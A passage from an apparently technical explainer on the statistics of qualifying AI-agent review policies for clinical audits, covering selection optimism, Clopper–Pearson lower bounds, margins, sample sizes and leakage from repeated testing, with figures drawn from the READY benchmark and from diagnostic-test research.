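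More cases help, but slowly when the shortfall is small. In the noise example, the chance that full automation looks acceptable is 46% with 100 development cases, 35% with 375, 19% with 1,500 and 4% with 6,000. The hospital needs roughly 5,000 cases to bring it down to 5%, because it has to distinguish a true reliability of 0.75 from the required 0.76. If the true reliability of full automation were 0.70, a few hundred cases would be enough.

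More tuning makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital tries several ways of prompting the agent, none of which changes its accuracy. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one version reached 285 correct verdicts would be 58% with two versions and 89% with five. Shared patients make the errors overlap, which lowers these figures, but every extra version still raises the chance above the 35% for a single version.

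### Evidence from diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have long studied this problem in diagnostic cut-offs, which work like routing thresholds. A doctor classifies a patient as positive if the test score is at or above the cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people the test identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) on a sample of patients. Many studies then report the cut-off's accuracy on the same patients.

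Ewald described the resulting bias in *Post Hoc Choice of Cut Points Introduced Bias to Diagnostic Research* (2006). Leeflang, Moons and colleagues measured it in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (2008), using simulations, where the true accuracy is known. When sensitivity and specificity were both truly 84%, studies of 40 people estimated them at about 90%, and studies of 200 people at about 86%. For a given sample size, the shape of the score distribution made little difference. More robust ways of choosing the cut-off, such as assuming a particular distribution for the scores, reduced the bias but did worse when the assumption was wrong.

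Simulated scores may be less messy than real ones, so a study of real patients is stronger evidence. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled data from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a nine-question screening form for depression. The pool held 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. They treated the pool as the whole population, so they knew that the Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 8. Then they drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found the best cut-off in each sample, and compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of the cut-off of 8 in the population.

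| People in each sample | Sensitivity too high by (points) | Range of cut-offs chosen | Samples that chose 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 2 to 21 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.9 | | |
| 500 | 2.2 | | |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5 to 11 | 33% |

The error in sensitivity is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as the formula for σ predicts, so 6.4 points at 100 people implies about 2.0 at 1,000. The error in specificity stayed within about one point at every sample size. It was smaller because only one person in ten had major depression, so in a sample of 100, sensitivity is estimated from about ten people and specificity from about ninety. A hospital with 375 audit cases has a similar problem if the errors it cares about are concentrated in a rare type of case.

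These figures also understate the problem. Levis and colleagues compared each sample's result with the accuracy of the best cut-off, 8. A cut-off of 3 or 15 that a small sample happened to favour would have a lower Youden index in the population, so the sample result would overestimate that cut-off's own accuracy by even more. In the notation above, they measured the distance from R̂_J to R_b, which is smaller than the distance from R̂_J to R_J because R_J is lower than R_b.

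An earlier study, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, applied the same design to 13,255 people who had completed a different questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, and found similar results. According to Levis and colleagues' summary, sensitivity was 7 points too high in samples of 100 and 1 point too high in samples of 1,000, while specificity was about 1 point too low at every size. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the Youden index is inflated but not that sensitivity and specificity each are.

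Combining many small studies doesn't remove the bias, because each study errs in the same direction. *N-terminal pro-B-type Natriuretic Peptides' Prognostic Utility Is Overestimated in Meta-analyses* (Potgieter, Simmers and Ryan, 2015) examined how strongly a high value of a blood marker of heart strain predicted a bad outcome, expressed as an odds ratio, where 1 means no relation. In studies with fewer than 100 patients, the odds ratio was 14.38 when each study used its own best threshold and 5.4 when one threshold applied to the whole cohort. The 95% intervals are wide (6.08 to 34.01 and 2.27 to 12.84), so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

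Arredondo Montero's (2025) literature review, *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, finds that nearly twenty years after Ewald's warning, researchers still frequently derive and evaluate thresholds on the same data, and that reviewers often rate such studies as having a low risk of bias. One reason is that reviewers see a stated threshold and assume the researchers fixed it beforehand. An auditor of an oversight policy can make the same mistake, because a threshold of 85% looks the same in the documentation whether the hospital chose it before or after seeing the outcomes.

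### Evidence from classifiers and AI agents

In machine learning, the equivalent of the cut-off is a setting that the analyst tunes, and the usual score is an error rate from cross-validation. Varma and Simon's 2006 paper, *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-validation for Model Selection*, tested how tuning affects that score. They created artificial datasets in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could beat a 50% error rate on new data. They then tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error. The estimated error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and on 38% for support vector machines, yet the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on independent test data. Cross-validation scores each classifier on cases held out from fitting, but the estimates were still biased because the analyst had used those scores to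 pick the setting. When Varma and Simon nested the tuning inside a second round of cross-validation, most of the bias went away.

Cawley and Talbot showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) that this bias is often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They trace it to variance in the selection score. Even when the score is unbiased for each fixed setting, searching for the setting with the lowest score gives misleading results if the score is noisy enough.

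The same effect probably explains part of the gain that Jiang and colleagues lost on FOLIO when they used an inner round of cross-validation to pick the rule family. The rest of the loss came from rounds that picked a worse family, but the paper's figures don't separate the two causes.

READY's clinical results offer a more direct look at the gap between selection cases and new ones. At a target of 0.71, the margin required a development score of at least 0.76, which for full automation means 285 correct verdicts out of 375. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each got 284 right on their own, so each needed only a little review. On the qualification cases their selected policies sent between 0.8% and 1.9% of cases to clinicians:

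| System | Correct on development cases, no review | Score of selected policy on qualification cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 284 of 375 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 of 375 | 0.774 |
| GLM-5.2 | 284 of 375 | 0.716 |

Three systems with identical development scores scored almost 6 points apart on new patients, where their average of 0.750 was one point below the lowest development score that could have selected them. Three policies on one shared set of patients are far too few to measure a one-point bias, but they show how little the hospital can learn from a development score at the boundary about which system it has.

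GLM-5.2 had the largest known drop at a target of 0.76. Its policy needed at least 0.81 on the development cases to be selected and scored 0.762 on the qualification cases, a drop of at least 4.8 points. Chance alone could occasionally produce such a drop, because the difference between a similar policy's scores on two random halves of 375 cases each has a standard deviation of about 3 points. This is also the worst of sixteen results, so it overstates the typical drop for the same reason that the best policy's development score overstates its reliability.

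Most of READY's other policies scored above the development requirement on new cases. They could still have dropped from their development scores, which coarse signals may have put well above the requirement. The two halves also weren't equally difficult. Agents do best when the answer is a definite Yes, and the qualification half had 180 cases with a reference verdict of Yes, compared with 172 in the development half.

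In READY, only 46% of policies across all targets and systems qualified when the hospital selected them without the margin, against 95% with it. Selection optimism explains only some of those failures. A policy whose true reliability equals the target almost always fails the lower-bound test, even if nobody selected it on any data, and a policy chosen to sit just above the target would mostly fail without any optimism. As many as 46% probably passed because the signals were coarse.

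### Whether one tuned number can overfit

Choosing a single threshold inflates the score only slightly if there are enough cases and everything else is fixed. In the random-walk calculation, a full scan of thresholds inflated the score by 1.7 points on 375 cases, and the inflation would be under 1 point on 1,500. An informative signal usually reduces this further, because some thresholds are then truly worse than others and are unlikely to be selected by luck. If the hospital has several thousand cases, has fixed everything but the threshold, and scores 10 points above its target, this inflation will not change its decision.

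The PHQ-9 results show how the objection fails in small samples. A cut-off on that questionnaire is one whole number between 0 and 27, and the researchers tuned nothing else, yet in samples of 100 people the sensitivity came out more than 6 percentage points too high. The relevant sample size is the number of cases that bear on the tuned quantity, which was about ten in those samples. A hospital that fits a threshold only for verdicts of medical ambiguity has a sample of about that size, even if its development set has 375 cases.

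The threshold is also often only the last thing the hospital tuned. It may have tried three ways of asking for confidence, dropped one that ranked cases poorly, and added a rule for indeterminate verdicts, all on the same patients. *Publication bias in situ*, a 2004 paper on how researchers' analysis choices distort their findings, counts the options in a very simple case. A variable with ten ordered values can be cut in two at nine places. If researchers may also compare a high group with a low group and leave out the middle, they have 36 more options. A hospital whose agent states ten confidence values has the same number of options if it allows a middle band, such as one in which a second agent checks the verdict before anyone accepts it. A report that gives only the final threshold leaves out most of this search.

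Changing a single number can also change the whole policy. Shrunken centroids, the first classifier in Varma and Simon's experiment, has one main setting, which determines how many features the classifier uses. Changing it changes the whole classifier, so neighbouring values don't share most of their decisions the way neighbouring thresholds on a fixed signal do. The hospital would face this problem if, for instance, it tuned how many past cases to include in the agent's prompt and reran the agent for each value.

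The objection is weakest when a policy's true reliability is close to the target, which is where the hospital most needs it to hold. In the noise example, the hospital tuned only the threshold, and the average optimism was a point or two. Yet it adopted a failing policy in a third to a half of all samples, because the true reliability of the option with the least review was only 1 point below the target. An error that small is harmless when a policy exceeds the target by 10 points, but searching for the least review uses up that margin.

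## Testing the frozen policy on qualification cases

The hospital now applies the frozen policy to the qualification cases and checks whether the lower bound reaches the target. How it calculates the bound depends on whether clinicians reviewed the escalated cases.

### Why freezing restores an ordinary test

Unlike the development patients, the qualification patients had no influence on the choice of threshold. Whatever threshold the hospital froze, it is a fixed number by the time their outcomes come in, and each of their cases ends correctly with the same probability, the policy's true reliability R. If the cases are independent, the number K that end correctly out of N follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin:

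P(K = k) = C(N, k) R^k (1 − R)^(N − k)

This holds whatever development set the hospital drew and however it searched there, so the hospital can try fifty prompts and a thousand rules during development without weakening the later test. If the search overfits, the frozen policy has a low R, and its count on the qualification cases will tend to be low too.

### The lower bound when every outcome is known

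Suppose clinicians really review the escalated cases, so that every qualification case ends either correctly or not. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who devised it. The analyst takes possible values of R and calculates, for each, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed k. The lower bound R_L is the value at which this probability is exactly 5%:

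Σ C(N, x) R_L^x (1 − R_L)^(N − x) = 0.05, for x from k to N

If the true rate were below R_L, a count of k or more would be even less likely. Statistical software can compute R_L directly as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1.

With 375 cases and a target of 0.76, 285 correct answers match the target exactly but fall far short of passing. A policy whose true reliability is 0.76 gets 298 or more correct in about 6.4% of samples, which is too often for 298 to pass. It gets 299 or more correct in just under 5% of samples, so the smallest passing count is 299, or 79.7% correct, nearly four points above the target.

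The 5% is the chance that a policy just below the target passes, so more than 5% of approved policies may miss the target. Suppose the hospital tests 100 policies, of which 90 have a true reliability just below 0.76 and 10 have one of 0.81. Four or five of the 90 will pass by luck. A policy at 0.81 reaches the 299 needed to pass about three times in four, so seven or eight of the 10 will pass. More than a third of the approved policies then miss the target, even though the hospital ran every test correctly. A careful search during development reduces this risk by sending better candidates to the test.

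### The lower bound when review success is assumed

In READY's audit study, each escalated case enters the calculation as the assumed a_h of 0.90 instead of as a success or a failure. Chatrath and colleagues then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound only to the verdicts that the policy accepted. If n of N cases clear the threshold, and p_L is the lower bound on the success rate among them, the bound on reliability is

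R_L = (n/N) p_L + (1 − n/N) a_h

For example, at a target of 0.76, the policy for the system GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of the 375 qualification cases to clinicians and accepted the other 334. Based on the published rates, about 249 of those 334 were correct.

1. The success rate among accepted verdicts is 249/334 = 0.746.
2. The estimate of R is (249 + 41 × 0.90)/375 = 0.762, just above the target.
3. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 249 successes in 334 is about 0.703.
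4. The bound on R is 0.891 × 0.703 + 0.109 × 0.90 = 0.725, which is below 0.76, so the policy fails.

The policy would have failed even if clinicians never made a mistake. They see 41 of the 375 cases, so the bound would rise only to 0.736.

For most policies there is some value of a_h at which the bound exactly reaches the target. Solving the formula for it gives the break-even review success:

a_h,min = (Y − (n/N) p_L) / (1 − n/N)

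For GLM-5.2, the required probability that clinicians resolve an escalated case correctly is about 1.22, which is impossible. For Claude Sonnet 5, clinicians must resolve at least 67.7% of the escalated cases correctly, and a hospital that adopts its policy can check whether its clinicians do.

The paper contradicts itself on one detail of this calculation. Its method section warns against treating the accepted share as fixed, because another sample of patients would put a different number of cases above the threshold. The appendix does treat it as fixed, at 334/375 for GLM-5.2. The variance of a single case's contribution shows what that leaves out:

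c a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)(a − a_h)²

Here c is the accepted share and a the success rate among accepted verdicts. The appendix's calculation includes only the left-hand term, which comes from accepted verdicts being right or wrong. The other term comes from variation in the number of accepted cases, and it adds c(1 − c)(a − a_h)²/N to the variance of the estimate. For GLM-5.2 the two terms are 0.169 and 0.002, and including both lowers the bound by about 0.0002. The correction is largest for GPT-5.6-Luna, whose success rate on accepted verdicts was the furthest below 0.90, but it only lowers that bound from 0.764 to about 0.763, which still passes.

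Using an assumed constant for a_h, the review success rate, matters more because a constant has no sampling error. GPT-5.6-Luna's policy accepted 219 verdicts, of which about 158 were correct, and escalated 156. Suppose clinicians had reviewed those 156 and resolved 140, the most they could without exceeding 90%. The total would be 298, one short of the 299 that a test on observed outcomes requires, so the policy would fail that test even though it passes with an assumed review success rate.

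### READY's results at a target of 0.76

With the margin of 0.05 and a 95% bound, fifteen of READY's sixteen policies qualified. These eight span the range of review burdens, with the counts of correct verdicts worked out from the published rates:

| System | Review burden | Accepted verdicts correct | Estimated R | Lower bound | Break-even review success | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
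| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 249 of 334 | 0.762 | 0.725 | none | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 244 of 295 | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.661 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 239 of 291 | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.690 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 221 of 264 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.677 | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 189 of 248 | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.851 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 178 of 228 | 0.827 | 0.797 | 0.805 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 158 of 219 | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.890 | Yes |
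| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | none accepted | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.760 | Yes |

Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only because its policy sends every case to a clinician. Its estimate and its bound are both 0.900 because the calculation uses only the assumption and no data. The result would be the same for any agent on any patients, and the paper marks it as "not a deployment".

GPT-5.5 needs a different caution because it also helped produce the reference verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues report that these verdicts came from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the last two were also among the sixteen systems under test. They had the full grading criteria when they produced the reference, so they weren't simply marking their own answers. But the three disagreed on 194 of the 750 cases, and where GPT-5.5 misread a record in both roles and one other system misread it the same way, the benchmark counts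 the mistake as correct. The lower bound accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for errors in the reference.

Chatrath and colleagues most emphasise the comparison between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The two models were almost equally accurate on the development half, but GPT-5.4's policy needed a third more review. The researchers attribute this gap to Sonnet 5's more informative confidence, which was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

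That explanation is probably right, but the two systems are less alike than the development scores suggest. Without any review, Sonnet 5 was correct on 282 of the 375 qualification cases (75.2%) and GPT-5.4 on 260 (69.3%), according to READY's breakdown of verdicts. The researchers chose this pair before looking at the qualification half, because the two accuracies were nearly equal on the development half. Systems picked for their matching scores will usually score differently on new cases, for the same reason that the top development score tends to fall. The policies' estimated reliability also differed, at 0.856 and 0.827. So the pair shows that a better signal reduces the review needed, but part of the difference in results comes from Sonnet 5 being more accurate.

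The size of the gap in review burden also depends on the assumptions. It is 27 percentage points if clinicians succeed 80% of the time, 10 points at 90%, and under 2 points if they never err. Under the stricter success criterion that counts process errors, the review burden is 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for the other system. The paper's text describes both systems as undeployable under that criterion, but its table shows both qualifying. Sonnet 5 needs less review in all these comparisons, so that finding is more reliable than the size of the gap.

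### What the margin pays for

The margin raised the share of qualifying policies from 46% to 95%. Chatrath and colleagues say it did so by absorbing selection bias, but it would have raised the pass rate a great deal even without that bias.

The reason is the width of the bound, which lies about 0.03 below the estimate in most rows of READY's results. Taking that width as typical, a policy that nobody selected on any data has these chances of passing:

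| True reliability above target | Chance of qualifying |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% |
| 1 point | 14% |
| 3 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 86% |
| 6 points | 95% |

A five-point margin therefore raises the pass rate from 5% to 86% when there is no optimism to offset. The width of the bound uses up three of the five points, more than the 1.7 points of optimism in the earlier pure-noise calculation.

High targets make the contrast even less clear. With the margin, a target of 0.85 requires a development score of 0.90, which is the clinicians' assumed success rate. Policies then send nearly all cases to review and pass the test almost automatically. Some of the policies that qualified only because of the margin did so by accepting almost no cases without review.

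Measuring the optimism directly would mean comparing each selected policy's scores on the development and qualification halves and averaging the difference over many random splits. READY's tables give the selected policies' scores only on the qualification half, so the 46% and the 95% can't show how much of the problem was optimism.

A margin is still useful, because a hospital that selects policies at the target without one and then applies the lower-bound test can expect most of them to fail. The hospital should base the margin on the expected width of the bound as well as the optimism, both of which depend on how many cases it has. For GLM-5.2, Chatrath and colleagues calculate that a margin of at least 0.075 would have been necessary, which would have raised the review rate from 10.9% to 32.0%. They could calculate this only by looking at the qualification cases, so a hospital in their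 position would need new ones to test the more cautious policy.

### How far a pass depends on the reviewers

A break-even value is useful only alongside an estimate of the reviewers' accuracy. The escalated cases are harder than average, at least for the agent. Subtracting accepted successes from total successes shows that Sonnet 5 was right on 61 of the 111 verdicts it would have sent to clinicians (55%), and GPT-5.6-Luna on 81 of 156 (52%). Sonnet 5's policy passes if clinicians raise accuracy on these cases to 68%. GPT-5.6-Luna's passes only if they raise it to 89%, which is one point from the assumed clinician accuracy.

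The best available evidence about the clinicians is indirect and comes from a small sample. They agreed with the reference verdict in 64 of 70 cases, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.84. Chatrath and colleagues recommend that organisations estimating review success from data use the lower bound in the formula instead of the estimate. With 0.84, the policies for GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would no longer qualify, leaving thirteen of the sixteen that do. Even combining the two bounds is slightly generous, because each has its own 5% chance of being too high. To keep the combined risk at 5%, the hospital can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence.

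The assumption also affects which policy the search selects, which is how GPT-5.6-Luna came to qualify at an assumed 0.80 and 0.90 but not at 0.85. The published bounds at 0.90 are enough to work out the others, because the bound falls by the review burden times the change in a_h:

| Assumed review success | Review burden of selected policy | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 56.0% | 0.772 | Yes |
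| 0.85 | 41.6% | 0.743 | No |
| 0.90 | 41.6% | 0.764 | Yes |

With weak reviewers, the lower threshold missed the required 0.81 on the development cases, so the search chose the threshold with 56.0% review. With reviewers assumed to perform at 0.85, the lower threshold just met the requirement, and the search chose it because it needs less review. The accepted verdicts then did worse on the qualification cases than on the development cases, and the bound fell short. If the hospital had kept the 56.0% policy while assuming 0.85, the bound would have been 0.800 and passed comfortably. At 0.90 the search chose the same threshold as at 0.85, and the more generous assumption alone raised the bound enough to pass.

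A hospital therefore shouldn't read "qualified at 0.80" as covering every higher value, unless it keeps the same threshold.

Low review success limits the targets a policy can meet. With review success assumed to be 0.80, 311 of the 496 selected policies sent every case to clinicians, and the highest target that any policy met while accepting at least some verdicts was 0.775.

### What a single split can hide

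Because READY used one random split for all sixteen systems, each comparison between them is on the same patients. But every result also depends on which 375 patients landed in which half. Each system's accuracy without review gives a good idea of how much, since it doesn't involve a threshold:

| System | Correct on development half | Correct on qualification half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 262 | 239 | −23 |
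| GLM-5.2 | 284 | 268 | −16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 273 | 260 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 284 | 283 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 272 | 282 | +10 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 266 | 279 | +13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 272 | +14 |

Over all sixteen systems, the two halves were almost equally hard, with 4,245 correct verdicts out of 6,000 on one and 4,239 on the other. The qualification half had more Yes cases, but this evidently didn't make it easier overall. Individual systems' scores still differed between the halves by as much as 23 cases, or six percentage points.

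This explains most of GLM-5.2's failure. Its accuracy before applying any threshold fell by 4.3 points from the development half to the qualification half. It looked as good as Claude Opus 5 on the development half, so the search gave it a policy with very little review. That policy left no margin for error when GLM-5.2's luck on the development half didn't carry over to the qualification half. If the halves had been swapped, another system might well have failed instead.

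The effect on a borderline pass is just as large. Suppose the true reliability of GPT-5.6-Luna's frozen policy equals its estimate, 0.796. The bound cleared the target by 0.004, while the estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, so the policy would qualify on only about six in ten new samples of 375 patients.

A model can fail qualification at one target and pass at a higher one, because a higher target makes the search select a more cautious policy. GLM-5.2 failed at 0.71 and 0.76 but qualified at 0.80, with 37.6% review and a bound of 0.816. GPT-5.4 failed at 0.71 but qualified at 0.76 and 0.80. GLM-5.2's bound of 0.816 also supports the claim that the same policy meets 0.76, so a hospital with that target could have used the policy if it had chosen it before seeing the results.

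Repeating the whole procedure over many random splits would show how stable the review burden and the pass rate are. Each split selects its own policy, so the results describe the procedure rather than any one policy. The splits also reuse the same patients, so a hospital can't count the passes as independent tests. A hospital that wants this information before freezing a policy should make the repeated splits inside the development set.

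### How many cases the test needs

The smallest useful qualification set follows from the case in which the policy makes no mistakes at all. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then 0.05^(1/N), and it reaches 0.95 at 59 cases and 0.99 at 299. A single failure pushes the requirement up by more than half:

| Failures observed | Cases needed for 90% | Cases needed for 95% | Cases needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
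| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

A test that allows no failures can reject a policy that is good enough. A policy with a true reliability of 98% meets a 95% target, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a mistake. With 208 cases and up to five failures allowed, it passes about three times in four. The hospital has to fix the number of cases in advance, because continuing to collect cases until the bound exceeds the target changes these probabilities.

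For targets like READY's, an approximate formula gives the number of cases at which a policy of true reliability R has an 80% chance of qualifying at target Y, if the hospital observes every outcome:

N ≈ [(1.645 √(Y(1 − Y)) + 0.84 √(R(1 − R))) / (R − Y)]²

When the target Y is 0.76, a policy at 0.86 needs about 100 cases, one at 0.81 about 430, and one at 0.78 about 2,800. The number of cases depends far more on the gap between the policy and the target than on the target itself. A hospital with few cases can't certify a policy that only just meets its requirement, so it is better off choosing one with more review.

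### Dividing scarce labelled cases

Every case in the qualification set is one fewer for choosing the threshold. A rough calculation shows what the division costs. The score on a development set of N_d cases has a standard error of about σ/√N_d, and the score on N_q qualification cases one of σ/√N_q, where σ is the standard deviation of a single case's contribution. READY's bounds imply that σ is about 0.35. For a 90% chance of qualifying, a policy selected right at the required development score then needs a margin of roughly

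δ ≈ σ [1.645/√N_q + 1.28 √(1/N_d + 1/N_q)]

before any allowance for optimism. With 750 cases in total, this gives:

| Development cases | Qualification cases | Margin needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 600 | 6.4 |
| 250 | 500 | 6.0 |
| 375 | 375 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 250 | 7.1 |
| 600 | 150 | 8.8 |

The minimum is at about one third of the data for development, but it is very flat. Optimism grows as the development set shrinks, which shifts the balance back towards an even split. READY's 375/375 split is therefore sensible. The usual split of 80% for fitting and 20% for testing is a poor choice here, because the hospital has little to fit and a demanding test to pass. Each extra point of margin also means more work for clinicians. For Sonnet 5, raising the target from 0.76 to 0.80 increased review from 29.6% to 41.6%, about three points for each point of reliability.

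Splitting the cases stops working when there are very few. If the hospital has 100 cases and halves them, the formula gives a margin of 17 points, so a target of 0.76 would require a development score of 0.93, which no policy can reach with reviewers who succeed 90% of the time. The hospital can instead skip the development set, choose a cautious threshold by judgement or take one from another organisation's study, and use all 100 cases for the test. The bound is then about six points wide. The threshold may be wasteful, but the test is valid because the hospital did not use those cases to choose it.

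The hospital can also label fewer cases if it assumes a value for review success. The agent's verdicts on the escalated qualification cases then don't enter the calculation, so clinicians only need to establish the right answer for the accepted ones, which are 264 of the 375 for Sonnet 5's policy. The time saved is best spent having clinicians review the escalated cases as they would in practice, so that the hospital can measure a_h instead of assuming it.

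### Later evidence

READY's published qualification results cover one workflow, and by early October 2026, about a month after the paper, no independent replication seems to have appeared. Xue and colleagues have announced further benchmarks and name an existing second healthcare workflow, *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can decide if a patient-safety event is reportable under a given jurisdiction's rules. *PSEBench* has 5,074 cases, some with missing information or an uncertain answer. If the cases are independent, an even split would leave 2,537 for qualification, and the typical bound would be about 1.2 points below the estimate instead of 3. A policy could then qualify with a smaller margin and less review, and a result as close as GPT-5.6-Luna's would depend much less on which patients were sampled.

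## Leakage through decisions and repeated tests

*Leakage* occurs when information from the qualification cases influences the policy or the decision to test it. A programming error can cause it, for example by including qualification cases in the threshold search. People can also cause it, even when every program works as intended. After a failed test, the hospital's staff know the estimate and the bound, and often which patients the agent got wrong, and any of this can influence their next decision.

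Chatrath and colleagues do not allow retuning on the qualification set, but they publish a good deal about how other policies would have scored on it. A hospital that reads these results in the appendices can't act on them without new cases.

### Changes made after the result is known

GLM-5.2 failed at a target of 0.76 but would have passed with a margin of 0.075. A hospital that adopts this margin needs fresh cases to qualify the new policy. Since 0.075 is the smallest margin that passes on these 375 patients, the policy could not have failed the test on them. The policy may well be good, since it sends more cases to clinicians. The hospital can still use the estimate from these patients as a rough guide, but it is now a second development score. It can also add the 375 cases to its development set. The hospital would also need fresh cases if it skipped the margin and raised the threshold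 until the bound reached 0.76.

Chatrath and colleagues explain why READY uses a margin, and their method requires an organisation to specify it in advance, but they don't explain how they chose their own value of 0.05. If they fixed it before looking at the qualification half, the 95% pass rate fairly describes what a margin of that size does, but if they tried several values and kept one that worked, the rate partly reflects that choice. A dated record of the decision would show which they did.

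Lowering the target is less harmful, provided the hospital keeps the same policy. GLM-5.2's bound doesn't depend on the target, so the hospital can still report with 95% confidence that the policy is at least 72.5% reliable. But if it then announces a requirement of 0.72, that requirement reflects the policy's score rather than how reliable the audits need to be.

A change in the success criterion can turn a failure into a pass even when the new criterion is stricter. Counting process errors as failures lowered GLM-5.2's development score, so the search chose a more cautious threshold with 44.8% review. That policy qualified with a bound of 0.781. A hospital that switched to the stricter criterion after the first failure would be giving itself a second chance to pass, even though it would appear to be raising its standards. The estimate of 0.811 under the new criterion is trustworthy if the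 hospital had always wanted that criterion, but the hospital needs new cases if the failure prompted the switch.

Staff may also reconsider which cases to include. GLM-5.2's policy accepted about 85 wrong verdicts among the qualification cases. If the hospital removed 17 of them on the grounds that the record was incomplete or the reference verdict doubtful, the bound on the remaining 358 cases would rise above 0.76. It could easily find 17 candidates, because clinicians disagreed with 6 of the 70 reference verdicts they checked, which implies about 30 disputed verdicts in 375 cases. Rechecking only the agent's failures corrects the reference errors that lowered its score but not those that raised it. The resulting estimate is too high and describes a selection of patients that the hospital won't see in practice. To avoid this, the hospital can write its exclusion rules before the test and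 have someone who doesn't know the agent's verdicts apply them to every case.

Switching to another kind of rule can be a milder form of leakage. The rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a clinician needed less review on average than the single threshold. At a target of 0.76, it needed less for ten of the sixteen systems and cut Gemini-3.1-Pro's review burden from 100% to 52.8%. Whether a case goes to review depends on its verdict and confidence, not on whether the verdict is right. Staff who had seen only the review burdens, with the correct answers still sealed, would therefore have learned little that could bias the reliability estimate.

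The published comparison, however, also reports which policies qualified. GPT-5.6-Luna needed only 28.5% review under the class-based rule but did not qualify, with an estimate of 0.790. A hospital that uses this comparison to pick the better rule for each system is using the qualification results, so it needs new cases to test its choice. It could have avoided this by comparing the two rules on the development half.

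Finally, a hospital can leave every policy unchanged but report only the ones that passed. Readers would see only policies with bounds above the target, without knowing whether the hospital tested fifteen or five hundred. The reported estimates would also be too high on average. Suppose a policy has a true reliability of 0.78 and the hospital observes every outcome. On 375 cases, the policy passes at a target of 0.76 about 23% of the time, and when it passes, its score averages about 0.81. The score is unbiased over all samples, but the report leaves out the samples on which the policy failed, where scores are lower.

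### How often a bad policy gets through

Suppose a hospital tests k policies, each on its own fresh set of cases, and none of them meets the target. Each test has at most a probability α of passing a bad policy, so each policy fails with probability at least 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all k policies fail with probability at least (1 − α)^k. The chance that at least one passes is therefore at most

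1 − (1 − α)^k

If α is 5%, the chance that at least one below-target policy passes is 5% for one test, 10% for two, 23% for five and 40% for ten, and it first exceeds 50% at fourteen. These are worst cases, in which every policy's true reliability is just below the target. If the target is 0.76 and the true reliability is 0.75, a policy passes a 375-case test only about 2% of the time, and at least one of five such policies passes about 9% of the time.

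The result changes if the hospital uses one qualification set for all five tests. If it chose the five policies before seeing any results, the tests tend to pass or fail together because they share patients. When the policies are nearly identical, the chance of at least one false pass stays close to 5%. However much the policies differ, that chance cannot exceed 25%, the sum of the five separate chances.

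If each result influences the next policy, neither limit holds, because the later policies are no longer independent of the cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who proposes 50 changes to a prediction model and tests all of them on the same 100 artificial cases. The model started out as good as it could be, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and whenever one did, pushed the model further in the same direction. Each test had an error rate of 10%, but at least one harmful change passed in 75% of the simulations. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, had improved by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

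Fifty independent tests, each with a 10% chance of approving a bad change, would almost always have approved at least one, so 75% is not high for that many tests. The fall in the AUC is more informative because it shows that a developer can fit a model to 100 test cases using only pass-or-fail answers.

A hospital can also get misleading results by testing a single process repeatedly while it runs. Lawyers who search large document collections have this problem. They rank the documents with a classifier, review them in order, and want to stop once they have found, say, 80% of the relevant ones. Many teams check progress against a random sample of relevant documents and stop the first time the sample suggests they have reached the goal. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that teams using this rule find less than their goal on average, because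 they are more likely to stop when the sample happens to overstate their progress. In the paper's simplest example, every document in a large collection is relevant, the goal is to find half of them, and the sample has ten documents. The team stops when it reaches the fifth sampled document, but on average it has then found only about 45% of the collection.

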